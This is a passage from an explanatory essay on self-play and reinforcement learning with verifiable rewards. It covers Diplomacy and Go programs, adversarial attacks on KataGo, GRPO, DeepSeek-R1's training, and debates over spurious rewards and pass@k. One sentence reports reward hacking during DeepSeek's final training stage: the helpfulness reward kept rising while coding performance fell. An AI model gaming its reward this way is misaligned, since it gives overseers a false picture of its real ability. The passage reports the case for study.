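where τ is how often people make the move, Q is its estimated value and λ sets the strength of the pull towards people. Suppose that people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the program values A at 0.2 and B at 0.3. With λ = 0.1, it plays A about 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it plays B almost always. Their program, Diplodocus, used a range of λ values to predict the other players and a low one to choose its own moves, so it expected human conventions from others while still playing to win.

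Diplodocus took part in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

The dependence on human data is even clearer in the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in words. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that a program learning from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model trained on messages from human games with planning that also stayed close to human play. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

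### Limits inside competitive games

StarCraft II, a real-time war game, pits one player against another, so the guarantee applies to it in principle. Yet DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million recorded human games, and a penalty kept it near human play during later training. The penalty was mainly meant to help the program explore. StarCraft II has so many possible actions that random play almost never finds a useful plan, so a learner that starts from scratch has little to improve on. AlphaStar then trained in a league of past versions and *exploiters*, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. It eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

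OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 without human games, but it relied on human expertise. Its designers wrote rewards for intermediate achievements, such as gaining gold or killing enemies, because learning from the final result alone would have been too slow. It also played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. It beat the world champions in 2019, but Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players still found ways to exploit it.

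Neither case proves that human help was essential. DORA learned the two-player version of Diplomacy without human games or intermediate rewards. It looked for new moves by making small changes to moves that already seemed good. Purely random sampling would have done badly. In one position, for example, only two combinations of orders let Austria dislodge a key French unit, and the chance of picking either at random was about one in a million.

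Self-play can leave serious weaknesses even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though they lose to amateurs. In the main attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked on other very strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

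KataGo beat every person who played normally, but it was far from an equilibrium strategy, which could not lose 97% of its games to any opponent. Self-play had taught it to beat the kind of opponent that self-play produces, and such opponents rarely build these rings. Amateurs beat the attackers, the attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of strength where we would expect few cycles under the spinning-top picture.

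Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Some of the same researchers later tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Fixing one known weakness in a policy is therefore much easier than making the policy hard to exploit in general, even in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice.

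### How other activities compare

The table shows how well five activities meet the conditions, and its last three columns are rough judgements. Software repair here means fixing a reported bug in a program that has automated tests. Of the activities in those three columns, it is the most like chess, because a computer can run a copy of the program thousands of times and a failed repair harms nobody. But tests can miss mistakes, and there is no opponent that improves along with the learner, so someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

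| Condition | Chess | Diplomacy | Software repair | Running a company | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite end | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | For one experiment, not for a line of research |
| Exact score | Yes | Yes | Partly; tests can miss bugs | No; profit is late and incomplete | Partly; measurements are noisy |
| Perfect, cheap simulator | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Rarely |
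| Failure costs nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a copy | No | No |
| Opponent at the learner's level | Yes, a copy | Copies, but they may not play like people | No | Rivals, but not matched to the learner | No |
| Two sides with opposed interests | Yes | No; alliances matter | No opponent | No; staff, customers and partners must cooperate | No opponent |

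## How far does a language model get with checkable answers alone?

Competition mathematics and programming meet several of the conditions that make self-play work, but they lack an opponent that improves with the learner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a large test of learning under these conditions. After pretraining, it learned from verifiers alone, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such results need careful interpretation, because researchers have since found that one widely used model improves on a mathematics benchmark even when its rewards are random.

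### How RLVR changes a model

For each problem, training goes through the same steps:

1. The policy writes several separate rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 for each problem.
2. A verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
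4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average rollouts become less likely.
5. The updated policy moves on to other problems.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates the advantage of rollout i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

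Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages depend on how many of the eight succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
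| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure gets a strong push downwards.

GRPO then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, where G is the number of rollouts:

J = (1/G) Σ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the current policy gives to the rollout, divided by the probability the rollout had when it was generated. The *clip* function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Dᵢ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to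 its pretrained version.

In practice, as Yang and colleagues describe, the calculation is done separately for each token. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy gave a token in one of the correct rollouts a probability of 0.50. If training raises this to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.91 instead of 1.73. At 0.60 the contribution reaches its limit of 2.08, and raising the probability further does not increase the contribution.

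GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout takes a wrong turn, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the wrong turn along with the correction. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), is meant to assess each point in the answer separately, using a second network trained to predict the final reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that prediction is especially hard for long answers, because the model may later reverse what it has written. The second network is also usually about as large as the policy. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning.

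### When every rollout is wrong

If a problem's rollouts all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all the rollouts fail in 85% of groups of 16. Self-play in Go avoids this because every game has a winner and a loser.

Later algorithms try to waste less effort on such problems. DAPO, a successor to GRPO, skips groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a model already trained with RLVR to guide a fresh copy of the same pretrained model. In one of every 16 rollouts, the guide replaces the copy's choice of token whenever the copy gives that token a much higher probability than the guide does. This stops after 60 training steps. The method beat DAPO on two pretrained models with 7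 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), but the guide first had to find correct answers on its own.

The pretrained model therefore has to solve some problems before RLVR can teach it anything. It averages 15.6% on AIME 2024, and on a problem with that chance of success, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct one 93% of the time. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

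Factors other than size also matter. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had developed for mathematics. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

DeepSeek also tried to bring AlphaGo's search to language models. It split answers into parts, searched among possible continuations using a network that estimated their value, and trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and limiting them could leave the search stuck on poor options. The value network was also hard to train, so repeated rounds did not produce the steady improvement seen in Go.

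### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek rewarded it equally for a correct result and for separating its reasoning from its final answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no reward models for these tasks. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

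The training tasks came from four areas:

- **Mathematics:** 26,000 exam and competition questions, each with a reference answer.
- **Programming:** 17,000 competition problems with hidden tests, and 8,000 bugs from real software projects with tests for the repaired program.
- **Science:** 22,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology.
- **Logic:** 15,000 puzzles and similar questions, some of them generated by programs.

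As in other RLVR runs, people supplied the verifiers and most of the questions, answers and pretraining text. DeepSeek's researchers also wrote the prompt that told the model to reason before answering, and they chose the tasks. They left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, so the model trained only on questions with short, checkable results.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, up from 15.6% for its own pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger baseline because it started from the same pretrained model and then went through more conventional training, with worked examples and some reinforcement learning. It scored 39.2%, so RLVR alone achieved roughly double the score of conventional training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score to 86.7%.

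The gains were largest on difficult problems. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of school competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also outperformed about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its work more often and tried alternative methods. By DeepSeek's count, words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started its algebra again.

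Nobody had rewarded this behaviour directly, but the model had seen a lot of mathematical writing in pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour was new. Some of the extra checking may also have come from a higher limit on answer length. The word "wait" became much more common after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, which led to a jump in both length and accuracy.

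### Why DeepSeek brought human data back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because its reasoning was hard to read, sometimes mixing Chinese and English, and was followed by only the final answer. It was also worse than its pretrained model at following formatting instructions, scoring 46.6% on the IF-Eval benchmark compared with 58.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests practical programming, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

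DeepSeek built the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. First, it trained the pretrained model to imitate several thousand solutions originally written by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. People had rewritten some of them in a more conversational style, a language model had rewritten others to match, and people had checked the results. Second, DeepSeek applied RLVR with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Third, it trained on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them correct reasoning answers that DeepSeek's own model had generated. The last stage combined RLVR with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

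| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the conversational examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After further RLVR | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The conversational examples made the model better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. Later training recovered the AIME score, but the released model still did worse than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on CNMO 2024, a Chinese national mathematics olympiad, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5% to R1-Zero's 75.8%. Human data was therefore not needed for high scores on these tests. DeepSeek used it mainly to make a better product, since users prefer reasoning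 that sounds like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek warned that this style could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used the safety and helpfulness reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

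The finished model's outputs were also useful for training smaller models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same pretrained model scored 72.6% when it was trained to imitate the 800,000 examples instead, which took less compute and involved no reinforcement learning of its own.

### Had the models seen the test questions?

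A model can score well on a benchmark because its pretraining text included the questions. DeepSeek removed texts that shared any ten-token sequence with a test question or its solution, about six million of them in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases, so benchmarks published before 2024 may still be contaminated.

Newer exams give a cleaner test. CNMO 2024 took place after DeepSeek stopped collecting pretraining text in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, about twice DeepSeek-V3's 43.2%. AIME 2025 appeared after DeepSeek-R1 was trained, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on it, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.2 for human participants. Memorised questions cannot easily explain differences this large, although new competition problems often resemble old ones.

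Pretraining text might also have contained reasoning written by earlier AI models already trained this way. Qwen2-Math-7B is a useful test because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. RLVR also improved its results on the newer exam, AIME 2025, where it scored 18.1% against 4.6% for the instruction-following version. This shows that a model can benefit from RLVR without having seen such reasoning, though the score was still low.

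### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising challenge to RLVR came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a later Alibaba model, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Their results included the following gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
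|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 27.1 |
| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

The model gained almost three quarters as much from random rewards as it did from correct ones. Under random rewards, a wrong rollout is as likely as a correct one to get a positive advantage, so the updates should have cancelled out over many problems.

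Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the policy already chooses a token 90% of the time. Its probability can't rise above 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1.11 and the upper limit of 1.2 never applies. But the lower limit stops any downward push once the probability falls to 72%. Random rewards push both ways equally often, and clipping cancels some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones, so the token tends to become more likely. Training can therefore strengthen habits from pretraining without any information about correct answers. The habit Shao and colleagues identified in this model was writing its reasoning as program code, which was associated with better answers.

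Other researchers dispute this explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given 60% of the text of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, managed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the report introducing Qwen2.5-Math acknowledged possible contamination because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar.

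A third account in the review centres on the strength of the starting model. Its proponents calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise found that the starting model matters, since one of two models trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards changed more than the other. Training on strings of random tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before them, even though the rewards carried no information. This suggests that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

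Part of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers measure the pretrained model's performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the pretrained model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no further training. If a study's prompt understates the pretrained model's ability, training can raise the score just by teaching the model to answer in the expected way. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding format alone is consistent with this.

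These problems do not affect all models and benchmarks equally. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whose questions are older than the model. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. A study that reports gains only for Qwen2.5-Math on older questions is therefore weak evidence that correct rewards taught the model anything. Newer models have to be tested on newer questions. AIME 2025 may not be a clean test for Qwen3-8B, another common choice for these experiments, because the exam took place before Alibaba released the model.

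DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results are harder to explain away. It beat DeepSeek-V3 just as clearly on an exam released after its pretraining text was collected. DeepSeek also set ε to 10 when it first applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1, because tighter clipping stopped the model learning from many tokens. That puts the lower clipping limit at −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so the clipping effect described above could not have helped. But DeepSeek did not report a run with random rewards, so its experiments don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

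## Does this training add abilities the pretrained model lacked?

Either sharpening or expansion could have produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain in pass@1 on AIME 2024. To tell them apart, researchers have to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem, and even then a single problem can be hard to classify.

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. But a group of eight training rollouts contains a success less than 1% of the time. A researcher who collects 1,024 answers will probably find a correct one and count the problem as solvable, while the training algorithm almost always receives eight failures.

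If training raises the success rate to one in ten, pass@1 goes from 0.1% to 10%, and the chance of a success in 1,024 attempts goes from 64% to practically 100%. This is sharpening, because the pretrained model was already more likely than not to find the answer within 1,024 attempts. In 36% of tests, however, the pretrained model would fail all 1,024 times, and the researcher would record the same change as expansion.

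### Pretrained models catch up when they get more attempts

The best-known test of this kind is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yue, Chen and colleagues published in April 2025. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each pretrained model with a copy that had gone through RLVR, using six benchmarks that ranged from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, to AIME 2024. Both models got the same prompt, with no worked examples. They also tested models that write programs and a model that answers mathematics questions about images. For these tasks, the starting models already had some conventional training, because RLVR tends to be unstable there when it starts from a raw pretrained model.

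With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the pretrained ones. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the pretrained models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Two of the strongest trained models available, DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, started nearly 30 points ahead but eventually lost their lead too.

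The curves could cross if, for example, training raised a model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% but lowered its rate on another from 2% to 0.1%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise the score that most benchmarks report while leaving a model nearly unable to solve some problems it used to solve. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR had more problems that it solved almost every time, but also more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the pretrained model could already solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve.

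A model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit on the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, at least one attempt had correct reasoning for 24 of the pretrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the pretrained model and four of six for the trained model. Lucky answers are much less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance, and there too the pretrained model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

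To test whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained models with six of them (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on the same 2,000 mathematics problems. All six fell short of the pretrained model's potential by a similar amount. On new problems of the same kind, their pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the pretrained model's pass@256. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, or making the trained model's answers more random, helped slightly, but the pretrained model still scored higher at large k. With longer training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

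The researchers also found that the pretrained model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most likely answers. This is weaker evidence for their claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning, because it covers only two AIME problems and the measure averages over every token in an answer. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one token with a one-in-a-million chance under the pretrained model, that token would change the measure by only about 1.4%.

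Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model beat the pretrained one at every k. An RLVR-trained version of the same model did not. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems than RLVR had taught it to solve. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned through RLVR, starting from a much larger pretrained model. The comparison shows that imitation can pass abilities from a large model to a small one, but not how the large model acquired them.

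### What "cannot" means

Some also argue that RLVR could never do better, whatever the algorithm. RLVR learns only from the policy's own rollouts, and each update in effect multiplies their probabilities by some factor. A probability of zero stays zero, so no amount of training can reach a solution that the pretrained model never generates.

Real networks don't satisfy the premise, because they never give a possible next token a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The argument can therefore be tested only for a stated number of attempts, such as 1,024.

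A success rate of exactly zero comes from the way researchers sample answers. A common setting, which Yue and colleagues used, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. A solution that needs any other token never appears, however many attempts the model gets. If training makes that token just likely enough to be kept, the problem looks newly solvable although the network has hardly changed.

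The argument is also wrong to treat each rollout's probability as separate, because all rollouts come from the same network weights. Reinforcing a technique on one problem therefore changes what the model does on others, including problems it has never solved. Suppose a hard problem takes ten independent decisions, and the pretrained model gets each one right one time in ten, so it solves the problem once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems, each needing one or two of these decisions, teaches the model to get every decision right half the time, it will solve the hard problem about once in 1,000 attempts.

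In this example, training only sharpens each decision, yet solving the whole problem is a new ability at any practical sampling budget. An answer can therefore be out of the pretrained model's practical reach even if each of its steps is plausible under that model. If RLVR teaches new skills by combining old ones, this is how it would do it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k, the measure used in these comparisons, overstates what a pretrained model can do. They found that such a model often reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

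Because there were hundreds of thousands of solutions, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning. It judged each solution several times, and they checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. With ordinary pass@k, they found the same crossing that Yue and colleagues had reported. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had finished collecting the pretrained model's text.

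The trained and pretrained models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the pretrained model quickly found sound solutions. The trained model also did no better on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the benchmark's many physics questions and free-form answers, since the DAPO training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 10% of rollouts reason correctly and 90% of these reach the right answer, while flawed rollouts reach it 5% of the time. Then 13.5% of all rollouts earn the reward, and a third of the rewarded ones contain flawed reasoning. In a large group, sound rollouts still have an average advantage of +2.24 and flawed ones −0.25, so GRPO favours sound reasoning. This depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer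 more often than flawed reasoning does. They accept that a bad habit from pretraining may sometimes lead to the right answer by coincidence, and that training would then reinforce it.

The size of the guessing effect remains uncertain. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves and found it mostly sound, but for AIME 2024 they could judge only six of the pretrained model's problems. The automatic judge covered far more solutions, but it makes mistakes, and it may favour the thorough style of a model trained with RLVR because it learned from another reasoning model's solutions. Guessing cannot explain the programming results.

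### Gains that losses conceal

An average such as pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, therefore tracked individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 school competition problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. They then gave the model 256 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks it had not trained on.

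The pretrained model had solved 711 of the 976 test problems at least once and failed the other 265. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of those 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are luck, as with the problem at the start of this section. If a problem's success rate has not changed, a single correct answer is equally likely to appear in the first test or the second, so one success after training doesn't show that training helped. The chance that five successes would all appear in the second test is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Luck alone would produce gains and losses about equally often, so the losses are clearly real. The evidence for gains comes from fewer problems, though 11 of the 265 reached five or more correct answers at at least one of the six points where the researchers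 tested the model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to where the training effort goes. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row at that rate is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but pass@256 is already almost 100%. The extra training still concentrates the model on the solutions it produces most often, which may make rare solutions to other problems less likely. As training went on, the share of training effort going to problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

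The researchers then trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO doesn't update the model on such groups, so they used a rule that lowers the probability of every wrong rollout even when all are wrong. The model had no correct solutions to copy and could only learn which attempts to avoid. Pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop could grow with the number of successes.

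This experiment shows that RLVR need not narrow a model's coverage. It is less clear that RLVR expanded it, because eight failures don't mean that the model is unable to solve a problem. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of failing all eight training rollouts. Much of the gain may have come from making rare successes more common.

A practical version of the method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, also did more to prevent losses than to add abilities. Its pass@256 matched the pretrained model's on the competition set OlympiadBench and was 0.2 points higher on Minerva. Its 10-point gain on AIME 2025 represents three problems out of 30, from a single training run. The method gave up some single-attempt accuracy in exchange, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

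### Help on the hardest problems

If a model never finds a correct solution, researchers can show it one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that it could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it. Finally, they ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's level.

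Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The pretrained or conventionally trained starting models had failed 538 test problems within 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. This balance is much better than the 38 gains and 152 losses in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it is partly due to the teacher's solutions, so it does not show what RLVR can do by itself.

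The starting scores also look suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500, while an older Qwen model without any reasoning training scored 49.8% on MATH500 in the same experiment. Wen and colleagues trusted the same DeepSeek model to judge competition mathematics. Something in the test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably lowered its scores, and training may have raised some scores by teaching models to cope with those conditions.

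In the same study, the effect of ordinary RLVR depended heavily on the starting model. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a slightly larger gain than with the curriculum, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 20% to 10%. Ordinary RLVR can therefore raise pass@256 even in a small model, at least under these test conditions.

### Longer training and tasks with several steps

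Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had trained too briefly, and on too narrow a range of tasks, to discover anything. This view motivated ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers saw new reasoning patterns emerge after RLVR but acknowledged a loss in pass@k. The developers of another model, AceReason-Nemotron, reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

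Longer training alone is unlikely to expand coverage, since both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that coverage shrank as training continued. If longer training does expand coverage, it probably has to be combined with something else, such as more varied tasks, new problems to replace those the model has mastered, or measures to keep its answers diverse.

A model could also have more to discover in tasks where it acts, receives information and acts again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A model limited to one search per attempt can't make the second search, however many times it starts over. The researchers therefore measured PASS@(k,T),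 the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of interaction each.

With 64 attempts and five rounds, the model solved 77 of 100 two-step questions before training and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one. Its pass@1 fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, while its pass@64 rose, the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not include, it gained three and lost three.

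Zhai and colleagues call the result a genuine expansion, but their data don't establish that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, and the mathematics results show that several problems can change status by chance. Their formal definition of expansion also requires a problem that the earlier model cannot solve in any number of attempts, which 64 attempts cannot test. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Another copy of the model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 problems, solved only 73 of the two-step questions. Nine questions were solved only by the RLVR model and one only by the imitator, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

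In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, to answer difficult questions by searching large document collections, sometimes over more than 100 steps. On questions that called for a report on biomedical research, they measured the model's best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, that score was higher at every k up to 16, and the trained model's best of two attempts beat the original's best of 16.

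They also sorted their own practice questions for a second search task by how often the original model succeeded in 16 attempts. Of the questions it had failed every time, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. The researchers had removed these questions before training, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish expansion from sharpening. The crossings in mathematics usually came at larger values of k, and a question with a 1% success rate will usually go unsolved in 16 attempts. If every "unsolved" question had a success rate of 1% and training raised it to 3%, about 39% of them would be solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is close to the observed figure.

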